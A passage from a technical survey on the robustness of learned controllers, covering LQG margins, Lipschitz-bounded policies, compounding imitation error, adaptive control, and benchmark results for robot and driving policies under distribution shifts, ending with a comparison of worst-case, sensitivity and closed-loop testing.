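Here σ is the intensity of the random disturbances and q is the weight on deviations relative to the cost of control. If both are 60, then d and f are both 10, and an actuator 1% stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. Stability also requires m to be above 0.92. Both limits approach 1 as σ and q grow. Even as σ and q approach zero, the actuator can be at most 6.25% too strong.

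The example shows that optimality doesn't guarantee a margin, though not every LQG controller is necessarily fragile. Engineers therefore have to check each design. Doyle suggests designing the filter as if there were additional noise, which gives up some optimality in exchange for robustness.

The same concern applies to a policy that maximizes expected return in one simulator. Xu and colleagues cite Venkataraman and Seiler (2019), who found that gradient descent also reached controllers with poor margins on Doyle's system. *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (2026) repeats Doyle's warning in work on replacing LQG controllers with a neural network. A network that copied an LQG controller perfectly would have the same margins. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019)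 prove a related trade-off, in which estimators that are as accurate as possible under the learned sensor statistics tend to perform poorly when those statistics change.

### Policy networks with a limit on their slope

A *Lipschitz-bounded* policy network is built to keep its Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit γ, whatever weights it learns. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tests such networks on pendulum swing-up and Pong.

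In the pendulum task, the best policy switches abruptly between full torque in opposite directions. A sensitivity limit of γ = 4 smoothed these switches and barely changed the average return (−157, compared with −153 without a limit). The smoother policy could still hold the pendulum upright with a delay of 0.1 seconds or a small adversarial attack, while the unrestricted policy could not. A tighter limit of γ = 3 reduced performance, which Barbara and colleagues attribute to the abrupt switching that the best policy needs. An upright pendulum is also unstable, so keeping it upright requires some minimum response to tilt.

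In Pong, the method of enforcing the limit matters too. *Spectral normalization* scales each layer so that it cannot enlarge its input, then multiplies the result by γ. This leaves the policy's actual Lipschitz constant well below the limit, because the inputs that one layer enlarges most are rarely those that the next enlarges most. *Sandwich layers* use a tighter calculation that considers neighbouring layers together. The table gives an estimate of the actual Lipschitz constant, the score without an attack (21 is perfect), and the size of the smallest ℓ2 attack that made the policy lose.

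| Network | Limit γ | Estimated constant | Score | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | Not tested |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | Over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

The Sandwich network with γ = 10 lost less than a point of its ordinary score and withstood attacks at least ten times as large as the standard network did. But when a Sandwich network and a network with spectral normalization both had an estimated Lipschitz constant of about 42, the Sandwich network scored higher and withstood attacks twice as large as the other did. The constant alone was therefore not enough to predict performance or robustness. The attacks were designed to change the network's output rather than lower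 its score, so other attacks of the same size may do more harm.

Other work reports similar drawbacks. In *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021), relaxing the limit on sensitivity improved performance without disturbances and worsened it with them. Relaxing the limit beyond 0.51 had no effect because the optimal policy already satisfied it. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that using one limit for all situations can rule out the best policy, since some situations need a sharper response than others. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) reports that earlier work on walking robots used these limits mainly to reduce shaking and usually applied the same limit in every direction.

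*CMR* (2026), a paper on walking robots, tries to derive a limit on lost return from a limit M on the policy's slope. If sensor errors have size at most δ, the loss over H steps is at most proportional to

H × L^H × M × δ

where L limits how fast the dynamics enlarge differences in states and actions. With L = 1.2 and 50 steps, L^H is already about 9,100. The proof also omits a term: a deviation changes the policy's next action by up to M times its size, and including this replaces L with L(1 + M). The same reasoning gives a growth factor of 1.2 + k for the scalar system, although the real factor is 1.2 − k. A Lipschitz constant limits the size of a response but not its direction, so an analysis that uses nothing else has to treat every correction as a possible push the wrong way.

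Another approach guarantees a stable loop instead of a smooth policy. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and Megretski, 2025) gives the network only the difference between the measured output and a model's prediction. With an exact linear model, this difference doesn't depend on the controller's actions, so an error can't circulate through the network. The paper proves that a stable Lipschitz network gives a stable Lipschitz loop if the system is nonlinear or only partly observable, but not both. If it is both, outside disturbances can destroy the guarantee that different trajectories converge.

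### Imitation errors that grow exponentially

*Compounding error* occurs when small mistakes by an imitator lead to states where it makes larger ones. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this growth can be exponential even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Their theorem concerns imitators that are smooth, use only the current state and have no randomness that depends on the state. For some tasks, the error in use over H steps is at least proportional to

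1.05^H × (error on the expert's data)

until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In one version, the first state variable follows one of these equations:

x₁′ = 1.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁

x₁′ = −0.875x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁

The demonstrations in this part of the task all start with x₁ = 0. The expert chooses u₁ = −0.75x₂, which keeps x₁ at 0 in both systems, so the data don't show which system is real. Both are stable without control, but in the first system this depends on x₂ pulling x₁ back, and copying the expert cancels that pull. If the imitator also adds a × x₁ to its action, the coefficient a must be between −2.5 and −0.5 to stabilize the first system and between −0.125 and 1.875 to stabilize the second. No value of a stabilizes both, so in at least one of the systems, any small mistake that moves x₁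 away from zero will grow.

Making the imitator less sensitive doesn't solve this. The theorem applies to policies with limited slope and curvature, and tighter limits raise the ceiling on the error. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both systems but would imitate the expert badly. In a simulation of the full construction, the ordinary imitator's error on held-out data fell during training while its error in use rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy tested.

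Knowing the dynamics would remove the difficulty, because the learner could consider only policies that stabilize the real system. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error in use is then at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × (error on the expert's data)

where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, and a deviation shrinks at least as fast as Cρ^t after t steps. For the scalar policies, C is 1 and ρ is the fraction kept, so the multipliers are 23 for k = 0.3, 4.1 for k = 0.9 and 3.2 for k = 1.2. The least sensitive policy has the smallest L but the largest multiplier, because it corrects deviations so slowly.

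If the system may be unstable without control, the growth can be as fast as 2^H for every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including policies with memory. This result requires a system with enough state variables and assumes that the expert's data cover too few situations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent exponential growth for smooth policies.

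In *action chunking*, a common technique in robotics, a policy plans several actions and carries them out before using a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent deviations from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. Over eight steps without feedback, a deviation that shrinks by 20% per step falls to 17% of its original size, while one that grows by 20% per step becomes 4.3 times as large. For systems that are unstable without feedback, they recommend adding noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the data show how the expert recovers.

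They argue that many robots meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller already moves the arm to each position the policy requests. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this on twelve simulated robot-arm tasks by adding a small error to one action and tracking the resulting deviation. Over 24 steps without replanning, the deviation clearly shrank by at least half in 0% to 5.5% of the states and clearly at least doubled in 3% to 31%, depending on the task and the source of the actions. In most of the remaining states, the change was too small to count as either.

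Goyal also let the policies replan at every step. This often stopped the clear growth but rarely made the deviation shrink, so the learned policies didn't use feedback to correct deviations reliably. Deviations usually grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the results don't show endless exponential growth. In one task, the share of states with clear growth was 70% over 8 steps and 21% over 24.

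### Adapting to a changed system

An *adaptive controller* estimates how the real system differs from its model and corrects for the difference while running. Suppose the growth coefficient in the scalar example rises from 1.2 to 1.35. The policy with k = 0.3 then keeps a fraction of 1.05, so the loop is unstable. With an accurate sensor, an added layer can compare the last movement with the model's prediction, find the mismatch of 0.15x, and subtract it from the next action. The loop becomes

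x_(t+1) = 1.05x_t − 0.15x_(t−1)

and deviations eventually shrink by about 12% per step.

This correction also raises the controller's immediate response to a new sensor reading from 0.3 to 1.3. If the true coefficient is still 1.2, a constant sensor error b now leaves a deviation of b instead of 3b, but the effect of random noise rises from 0.69 to 1.30 times its standard deviation. Practical methods filter the correction to limit its response to fast noise.

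*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) combines this kind of control with Wasserstein balls. Its method, *distributionally robust adaptive control*, starts with a known nominal model and a controller designed for it. An adaptive layer then keeps the real system's state distribution within a specified Wasserstein distance of the nominal one at every moment. Unlike in ordinary distributionally robust optimization, the controller helps determine the size of the uncertainty set, because better correction keeps the real distribution closer to the nominal one.

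The specified distance also limits the expected cost, by the earlier bound based on the Lipschitz constant of the loss. A planner can use the same distance to leave enough room around obstacles. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues, 2025) does this with neither samples from the true distribution nor an uncertainty set specified beforehand. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) adds a second Wasserstein ball for uncertainty about the surroundings, and the size of that ball does depend on samples.

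### Which guarantees need a model?

A guarantee about the policy's output requires no information about the controlled system, but a guarantee about the feedback loop always requires some, though not necessarily a full model.

| Guarantee | Required knowledge of the controlled system |
|---|---|
| A limited change in observation causes a limited change in action | None |
| Low policy sensitivity alone keeps the loop stable | The system is stable without control, and its worst-case gain has a known limit |
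| Sensor errors have a limited effect (H-infinity norm) | A model, usually linear, and a limit on its error |
| A network that receives prediction errors keeps the loop stable | A model |
| Long action chunks prevent exponential imitation error | The system is stable without feedback, and deviations shrink at a known minimum rate |
| Noisy demonstrations prevent exponential imitation error | The expert's control makes deviations shrink |
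| Adaptive control keeps the states near their nominal distribution | A nominal model and limits on how the real system may differ |

Engineers can estimate a model from data, but the guarantee then depends on the size of the estimation error. In the scalar example, if the estimated growth coefficient is 1.2, an error of up to 0.15 is too large to guarantee stability with k = 0.3, while an error of up to 0.6 is small enough with k = 0.9.

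## Tests of robot and driving policies, one kind of change at a time

Guarantees about a closed loop require a model of the system or known limits on its dynamics. Few camera-guided robots have either, so researchers test them instead. They change something in a simulated scene, such as the lighting or the position of a bowl, run the policy, and count how often it finishes the task. Most of these tests measure success under conditions the researchers chose, so they provide evidence about worst-case performance and feature sensitivity without strictly measuring either.

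### High scores in familiar scenes

Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action* policies, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These policies are often tested on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a chocolate pudding in a basket. Several now succeed in more than 95% of attempts, but in scenes that closely resemble their training data. LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 benchmark by Fei and colleagues, changes the scene before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) also changes it while the robot is moving. It tests 17 policies on eight tasks, with 22 changes present from the start, such as a tilted camera, and 20 made during the attempt, such as moving the target. Most of its percentages are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 attempts at each pair of tasks under each change.

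Without any change, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts. Changes present from the start of an attempt lowered a policy's average success rate by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, and changes made during the attempt lowered it by 16.7 to 32.5 points. FastWAM had the second-highest success rate without changes, 97.8%, but the largest loss from changes present from the start.

Rewording the instruction had little effect. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 94.6%, but a policy that never used the instruction would do just as well. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also describes trials with meaningless tokens in place of the instruction, in which the robots moved almost exactly as before. When the target object was missing, they still made the motions of grasping it. The paper gives no counts for these examples, so it isn't clear how many of the 17 policies ignore their instructions. But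 the examples show that rewording is a poor test by itself. Besides tolerating new wording, a policy should respond to a change in meaning, and testing that requires an instruction with a different meaning.

A policy can also do worse by reacting to a change than by missing it. When an obstacle appeared in the robot's path, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 21.1% of attempts. It succeeded in 41.3% when its camera images were frozen briefly, starting just before the obstacle appeared. For Cosmos Policy, the figures were 9.0% and 50.0%. Without an obstacle, freezing the images made both policies slightly worse. A robot should respond to obstacles, so these policies were sensitive to the right feature but responded to it badly.

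### Counting the outcomes that changed

A success rate can stay almost the same while many individual outcomes change. Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks twice, once in normal light and once in dim light, with everything else identical. If 20 attempts turn from success to failure and 18 turn from failure to success, the success rate falls by only 2 points, although 38 outcomes changed. In general,

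drop in success rate = (successes that became failures − failures that became successes) / number of pairs

*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this paired analysis to the policy GR00T N1.5 in a simulated kitchen. It kept the four of 16 candidate tasks that the policy could already do in at least 12 of 20 attempts, including washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet. The policy then attempted each task from 20 starting situations, once without a change and once under each of 12 changes, for a total of 1,040 runs. Both runs in a pair used the same random seed, so the policy's own randomness could not explain a difference. The table gives seven of the 12 changes, each with 80 pairs.

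| Change | Success to failure | Failure to success | Outcomes changed | Drop in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 40% of normal | 10 | 8 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Camera turned by up to 2° | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Camera turned by up to 6° | 21 | 6 | 27 | 18.8 |
| Camera turned by up to 10° | 18 | 7 | 25 | 13.8 |
| Robot's starting position, largest error | 24 | 3 | 27 | 26.3 |
| Slight blur | 22 | 7 | 29 | 18.8 |
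| Strong blur | 59 | 0 | 59 | 73.8 |

The two columns on the right correspond roughly to the two notions of robustness. The drop in success rate measures how much performance is lost under one shift, while the number of changed outcomes measures how strongly the result depends on one feature. Dim light changed 18 of 80 outcomes but barely lowered the success rate, because new successes nearly offset new failures.

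Pairing also helps to separate harm from chance. If a change did no harm on average, each altered outcome would be as likely to go from failure to success as from success to failure. With 18 altered outcomes, the two counts would typically differ by about √18, or 4, so the difference of 2 under dim light is no evidence of harm. Changing the starting position altered 27 outcomes, and the counts differed by 21, far more than the 5 or so expected by chance. Turning the camera by up to 10° did less damage than turning it by up to 6°, but the difference was four episodes and may be chance.

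But a changed outcome doesn't prove that the policy relied on the light, because these tasks are long and a small difference in an early movement can grow. Two runs in unchanged scenes with different random seeds would probably also disagree in some cases. The number of such cases would be the natural baseline, but *RoboCasa-Shift* doesn't include it.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how far the robot got before it failed. A camera turn of up to 6° and a slight blur each lowered performance by 18.8 points, but 4 of the 21 new failures with the turned camera came before the first step of the task, compared with 8 of 22 with the blur. These samples are small, but with strong blur all 59 new failures came before the first step.

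### Does robustness to one change carry over to another?

For individual kinds of change, it mostly doesn't. These are success rates for three policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, averaged over its four groups of tasks.

| Policy | No change | Degraded images | Different starting pose of the arm | Different container opening | Delayed or slower control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.2% | 42.9% | 69.6% | 0.0% |
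| FastWAM | 97.8% | 9.8% | 85.1% | 80.3% | 2.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 80.8% | 98.8% | 12.1% | 86.7% |

The three perform almost equally well without a change, but each ranks first under at least one kind of change and last under another. Timing was the most extreme case, with 15 of the 17 policies at 5% or below.

The timing of a change can also matter. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the place where it had to put the object moved before the attempt, and in 29.2% when it moved during the attempt. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the change came before the attempt and 60.8% when it came during the attempt, perhaps because some of the camera movements during an attempt were brief.

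Averages over many changes are more consistent. OpenVLA and π0 had the two lowest averages both for changes at the start and for changes during the attempt. But they also had two of the three lowest scores without any change, so the consistency may reflect general skill rather than robustness that carries over from one kind of change to the other.

Training on one collection of changes didn't help much with another. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one trained on the original LIBERO tasks and the other on a mixture that included LIBERO-Plus data. Under changes made at the start of an attempt, the first averaged 59.3% and the second 59.2%. Under changes made during the attempt, they averaged 64.3% and 63.8%.

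Training on the same kinds of change helped more. Fine-tuning π0.5 on 800 demonstrations with ten changes, mixed with 800 ordinary ones, raised its success under those changes from 47.9% to 70.1% on tasks left out of the fine-tuning. Most of this gain came from obstacles in the path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a changed camera, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. This shows that training on a change can help with the same change on new tasks, but not that it helps with new kinds of change.

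A small change to an image can harm a policy more than a much larger one. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of π0.5 on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur reduced its performance to 33% of normal. The strongest brightness change altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. GR00T N1.5 showed the same pattern in the kitchen. But blur hardly affected Korkmaz's SA-DDQN policy for BankHeist, which collapsed under a change in brightness and contrast.

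*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a rarely tested change by adding mirrors to simulated robot scenes. It compares five policies with no mirror, one mirror, two mirrors and a mirrored tabletop. Averaged over the three mirror conditions, success fell by 10.8 to 56.7 points, depending on the policy. The mirrored tabletop caused the largest single drop, 62.5 points.

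A mirror is also a physical obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with matte panels of the same shape. Between 50% and 88% of the failures specific to mirrors happened without any recorded contact between robot and panel. The robots' movements suggest that they sometimes reached for the reflection and sometimes misjudged the real object's position. The reflection changes many pixels but not the task, so the policies were sensitive to something they should have ignored. None of the 42 changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds a mirror.

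Wibowo and colleagues also found that results did not carry over from one kind of change to another, in a much simpler setting. They trained three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) in a grid world and then changed one component of the interaction at a time. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which component had changed, and none was best under every change. The algorithms kept learning after the change, so the results combine the initial drop in performance with the speed of recovery. The proposed score combines performance before and after the change with how much an algorithm recovers and how long it takes. They report the initial drop separately, and only that drop matters for a policy that stays fixed after deployment. They also reviewed a selection of published studies and found none that tested a change in the observation mechanism or in how the trained policy runs.

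### Do single changes predict combinations?

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.6% of attempts with a different container opening and 94.2% with differently coloured objects, but only 12.5% with both changes. If the two changes acted independently, the combined success rate would have been about 66%, the product of the two separate rates. Four other policies also did well under each change alone and succeeded in between 9.2% and 12.9% of attempts under both.

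These scores may reflect impossible tasks rather than a strong interaction between the changes. The benchmark has eight tasks, so five very different policies would all score near 12.5% if the combination left one task easy and made the other seven impossible. The human review that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes covered the tasks with single changes, and reviewing the combinations in the same way would show whether those tasks can still be done.

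Some combinations were even easier than one of their parts alone. π0.5 succeeded in only about 20% of attempts when something blocked the place where the object should go, but in 73.8% when the robot's joints were also knocked out of position. An extra disturbance shouldn't help that much, so it may have changed when the blockage appeared or whether it mattered. Another combination was much harder than either of its parts. π0.5 succeeded in about 65% of attempts after losing an object on the way and in 94.2% when the instruction was reworded halfway through, but in only 17.5% when both happened.

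Other pairs of changes behaved as expected. π0.5 scored 80.8% when both an object's size and the table's texture changed, the same as when only the size changed and close to the 76% that independence predicts. Results from single changes therefore predict the effect of some pairs reasonably well and others very badly, and we can't tell from those results alone which pairs they predict well.

Driving policies show the same problem, with fewer odd results. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained policies that choose steering and throttle from camera images. They used VISTA, a simulator built from recorded drives, and changed up to three of five factors at once: rural or urban scenery, season, weather, time of day, and the other road users. They averaged each result over several routes and random seeds. Switching from rural to urban roads lowered performance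 by about 31%, as did switching from day to night. Changing the other road users lowered it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%.

The effect of two changes together wasn't simply the sum of their separate effects. Some changes partly offset each other, while combinations of season and time of day were especially harmful. Training on winter and snow gave the most robust policy when one factor changed, but training on rural summer roads gave the best results across all the changed conditions. An engineer who compared training sets one factor at a time would therefore have chosen the winter and snow data.

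Success also depended heavily on the type of network. Without pretrained features, a plain network averaged 36.9% success under changed conditions, a convolutional network 40.4% and a vision transformer 57.2%. All three scored below 50% once three factors changed. Policies that used features from large pretrained image models averaged between 84.0% and 88.5%, but the best of them needed about 2.4 seconds per image, in which time a car at 100 km/h covers 65 metres. Giving the transformer 16 successive images instead of one lowered its average to 49.2%, which is consistent with the copycat problem but could have another cause.

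Chen and colleagues tested combinations of changes, using settings based on two earlier robotics projects. In one test, they varied the friction, weight and motor strength of the one-legged Hopper robot, pushed it, added noise to its motors and delayed its actions by one or two steps. The other test used a robot arm that pushes an object. In both tests, the combined changes did more damage than any single change, and the two policies tested fell below half of their normal scores. Changed dynamics were the most harmful single change, but the order of the others depended on the task. Delays reduced Hopper's score by about two-thirds, while moving the goal reduced the arm's score by about a quarter.

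### Does worst-case training help with other shifts?

*RobustRLlib*, which contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones, has the broadest evidence on this. An earlier benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium by Gu and colleagues, disturbs observations, actions, rewards and the environment, and it showed substantial weaknesses in the methods tested on it. By Chen and colleagues' count, only four robust algorithms had been evaluated on that benchmark. The main comparison in *RobustRLlib* covers 20 algorithms and 220 changed settings, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per setting. Scores run from roughly 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert or other reference policy.

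As a group, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes. Their advantage was smallest, at 5.1 points, under the strongest changes, where it would have been most useful.

These 220 settings change things like gravity, friction, wind, body shape and motor strength, and in some an opponent resists the policy's actions. None of them changes the observations, so ATLA and ATLA-SA, two robust methods that train against an opponent that falsifies observations, faced only shifts they hadn't trained for. Together with the method by Ding and colleagues, which targets spurious correlations, they scored 5.5 points higher than the standard algorithms they build on (95% interval 2.8 to 8.3). Two methods whose training is better suited to these settings, because it varies physical conditions or applies forces, gained only slightly more, at 6.6 points (3.8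 to 9.6).

This result is limited evidence of robustness. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, while the standard algorithm they build on trained for 2 million, and ATLA-SA also has a memory of past observations. A policy that is better at the task will usually score higher under a shift too, even if it is no more robust. A fair test would give all the policies the same training and compare how much each one's score drops under the shift.

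Chen and colleagues also tested algorithms in 44 settings that separate the kinds of shift. The kind of shift an algorithm was designed for didn't reliably predict where it did best. ATLA-SA led under changed observations, as intended, but also under changed actions. DR-SAC, which randomizes physical conditions, led under changed dynamics and also under delays. Algorithms that learn only from recorded data gained less from robust training. Three that use learned models to simulate future states scored 2.5 points higher than their common base algorithm, but the interval includes zero (−0.3 to 4.9).

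Worst-case training often gives policies some advantage on other shifts, but not reliably. In Ding and colleagues' driving tasks, where a correlation between brightness and traffic changed, training against an adversary did worse than standard training. The two policies that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* lists as robustness-oriented lost 33.1 and 35.4 points under changes at the start, slightly more than the median policy's 32.9.

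A policy can also fail in a way that its score doesn't measure. In a simulated drawer-opening task, one robust algorithm in *RobustRLlib* opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but none of those episodes stayed within the limit on joint strain. Another robust algorithm, which penalized such strain, opened the drawer equally often and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

### Searches for the worst case and lists of conditions

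Only *RobustRLlib* searches for harmful inputs. In two of its settings for Hopper, an attacker may change each observation by up to 0.02 or 0.05 and looks for the change that most alters the policy's action. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this kind of attack barely hurt Walker2d, while an attack aimed at low returns cut the score by four-fifths, so *RobustRLlib*'s attack gives an optimistic estimate of worst-case performance. The attack also requires a network without memory, so ATLA-SA's lead under changed observations may come mainly from tests with random noise. In the settings where an opponent resists the policy's actions, the opponent follows a fixed rule and doesn't search.

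*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, *RoboCasa-Shift*, the mirror test and the driving study all use lists of chosen conditions. The lowest success rate on such a list is a robust value in the exact sense, with the list as the uncertainty set. For *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, this figure barely distinguishes the policies, because all 17 fell to about 6% or lower under at least one of the 22 changes at the start. The benchmark instead ranks policies by their average, which gives a small camera error the same weight as a new table texture. Neither figure reflects how likely the changes are.

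Picking the strongest setting of each change doesn't guarantee finding the worst case either. The camera results for GR00T N1.5 show that a larger error isn't always more harmful, and the list contains only the few values tested. A search between those values might find a worse one.

### What the simulators leave out

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* doesn't vary mass, friction or stiffness. When a robot "drops" an object, the simulator places the object somewhere within reach instead of letting it fall. The test therefore shows whether a policy can find and pick up the object again, but not whether it can cope with a bowl that bounces or breaks. *RoboCasa-Shift* uses only simulation, and Wang and colleagues say that its results still need checking on real robots. They also couldn't compare policies, because the two others they screened succeeded in 1 and 2 of 40 attempts in unchanged scenes.

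Hardware measurements can show whether the size of a simulated change is reasonable. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues took the delay (83 milliseconds) and the noise in the motor commands (0.020 radians) from logs of the real robot. These values correspond to the second of the four levels in the simulation, so the two highest levels were harsher than anything in those measurements. The measurements do not establish that the simulated robot reacts to an 83-millisecond delay as the real one would.

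Liu and colleagues also tested π0.5 and FastWAM on real robots. Both had lower overall success with an upright mirror and on a mirrored tabletop, so the problem with reflections isn't just an artefact of computer graphics. These tests don't measure how often a robot will encounter a mirror, which depends on where people use it.

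## Which notion to require of a deployed controller

Before a company releases a learned controller, it has to decide whether to limit the policy's worst-case loss, limit the policy's sensitivity to each feature, or require the complete system to perform safely in the conditions where people will use it.

### The argument for the worst case

Rare conditions come up often in a large fleet. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that about 3.2 million Teslas have Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. If each of these cars made two trips a day, a condition that arises on one trip in a million would arise about six times a day. Such a condition barely changes the average return. If an ordinary trip has a return of 100 and a trip in that condition has a return of −10,000, the average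 falls by only 0.01. An attacker can also create the condition, and then its natural frequency doesn't matter.

The main objection to a worst-case figure is that it covers only its uncertainty set, which researchers have often chosen for convenience. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed well over fifty papers on defending networks against attacks. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly, as measured by some norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need a change that people couldn't notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match only has to keep it watchable, so they can crop the picture. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

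This is a good criticism of the sets, but not of the worst-case criterion itself. An engineer can instead define the set by named conditions, such as fog with at least 50 metres of visibility, or the loss of any one camera. That works only if the engineer knows which conditions to name. Protecting against the wrong set can do harm if it reduces ordinary performance. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists invisible changes but misses more unaltered signs.

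### The argument for sensitivity

Sensors often fail one at a time. Suppose a car has three cameras, and each fails on one trip in a thousand, independently of the others. Exactly one camera then fails on about three trips in a thousand, while two or more fail on about three trips in a million. Measuring how much the policy depends on each camera therefore covers nearly all the failures. If the measurement shows that the policy depends heavily on the left camera, the engineer can add a second one or retrain the policy with that camera sometimes covered. A low worst-case score is less useful for choosing a fix unless somebody finds out what caused it.

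The weak point is the assumption that the cameras fail independently. If fog blinds all three on one trip in a thousand, multiple failures are more than 300 times as common as calculated. Single-feature sensitivities don't measure harm, and they can miss such failures completely, as they did for the median of three sensors.

One can answer both points by treating fog itself as the feature and measuring how much it changes the outcome of the trip. This keeps the advantage of naming a cause, but it requires driving the car or simulating it, so the engineer now needs a test track or a model of the car.

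### The argument for testing the whole system

A third view is that only closed-loop performance across a stated *operating domain* counts, because passengers care about whether the car crashes. The operating domain is the set of conditions that the controller has to handle, such as types of road, speeds and weather. On this view, worst-case searches and sensitivity measurements are ways of estimating closed-loop performance.

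*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) shows how this can work for a simulated emergency-braking system. *Falsification* is the search for a run that breaks a requirement. Here the requirement is that the car must never hit a stationary car ahead. The car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres away. Radar measures distances of up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system relies on a neural network to detect cars in camera images.

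There are far too many possible images to test them all, so Dreossi and colleagues first simulate the system with two substitutes for the real network, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. If a combination of speed and distance leads to a crash even when the network is always right, perception isn't the problem. If it is safe even when the network is always wrong, they don't need to examine the network there. For the remaining combinations, which are safe only when the network is right, they search for images that the real network gets wrong by varying the other car's distance, its position across the road and the brightness. They then add those errors to the simulation.

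The table gives results for six combinations in which the network missed the car.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Smallest distance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.6 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.9 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.4 m |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.4 m |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.7 m |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.9 m |

A negative distance means that the simulated car drove through the obstacle. Missing the car led to a crash in three of these runs and was harmless in the other three. At 25 mph, it caused a crash from 40 metres but not from 45. The network tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. When Dreossi and colleagues moved the obstacle to one side in the second run, the network detected it and the car stopped with 9.1 metres to spare. A different network failed to recognize a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the system uses radar at that range.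 A sensitivity measurement could have revealed the dependence on road position, and a worst-case search could have found the missed cars, but finding out which errors led to crashes required simulating the whole system.

The objection to relying on closed-loop tests is that a search may miss a crash that can happen. Dreossi and colleagues say that nobody can expect a proof of safety for systems this complex. Field trials have the same limitation. The comma.ai trial covered more than 40,000 trips with each version of its controller. If a failure never occurred in 40,000 trips, we could be 95% confident that its rate was below about 1 in 13,000. But if only one trip in a thousand was foggy, the trial included about 40 foggy trips, and the failure rate in fog could still be as high as 7%.

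More trips would help, but searching where failures are likely is more efficient, and the other two measures can guide that search. Dreossi and colleagues suggest using sensitivity analysis to choose how to change the images. Simulating a network that is always wrong can also rule out large parts of the domain, although it isn't a true worst case, because intermittent errors might do more harm than constant ones in some systems. Closed-loop performance therefore seems the best requirement, with worst-case searches and sensitivity measurements as the main tools for finding violations, though how much each contributes depends on the kind of failure.

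### A failed sensor

Testing a policy against a list of actual faults gives both its worst case and its sensitivities. The policy for the one-legged Hopper robot receives eleven sensor readings. If each reading can freeze, drop to zero or jump to its maximum, there are 33 single faults, all easy to simulate. The lowest return is the worst case over this set, and the full list of returns ranks the sensors by how much their faults affect performance. Testing every pair of faults in different sensors adds 495 combinations and would reveal cases where a sensor and its backup fail together.

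Measurements based on small changes could easily miss the problem, because a broken sensor's error can be large. A speed sensor stuck at 30 metres per second is off by that much when the car stops. The policy's immediate reaction can also be misleading. In the scalar loop, a constant sensor error caused the largest deviation under the policy that reacted to it least. Breaking each sensor in turn and running the whole system is the test most likely to reveal the problem.

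### A change in the controlled system

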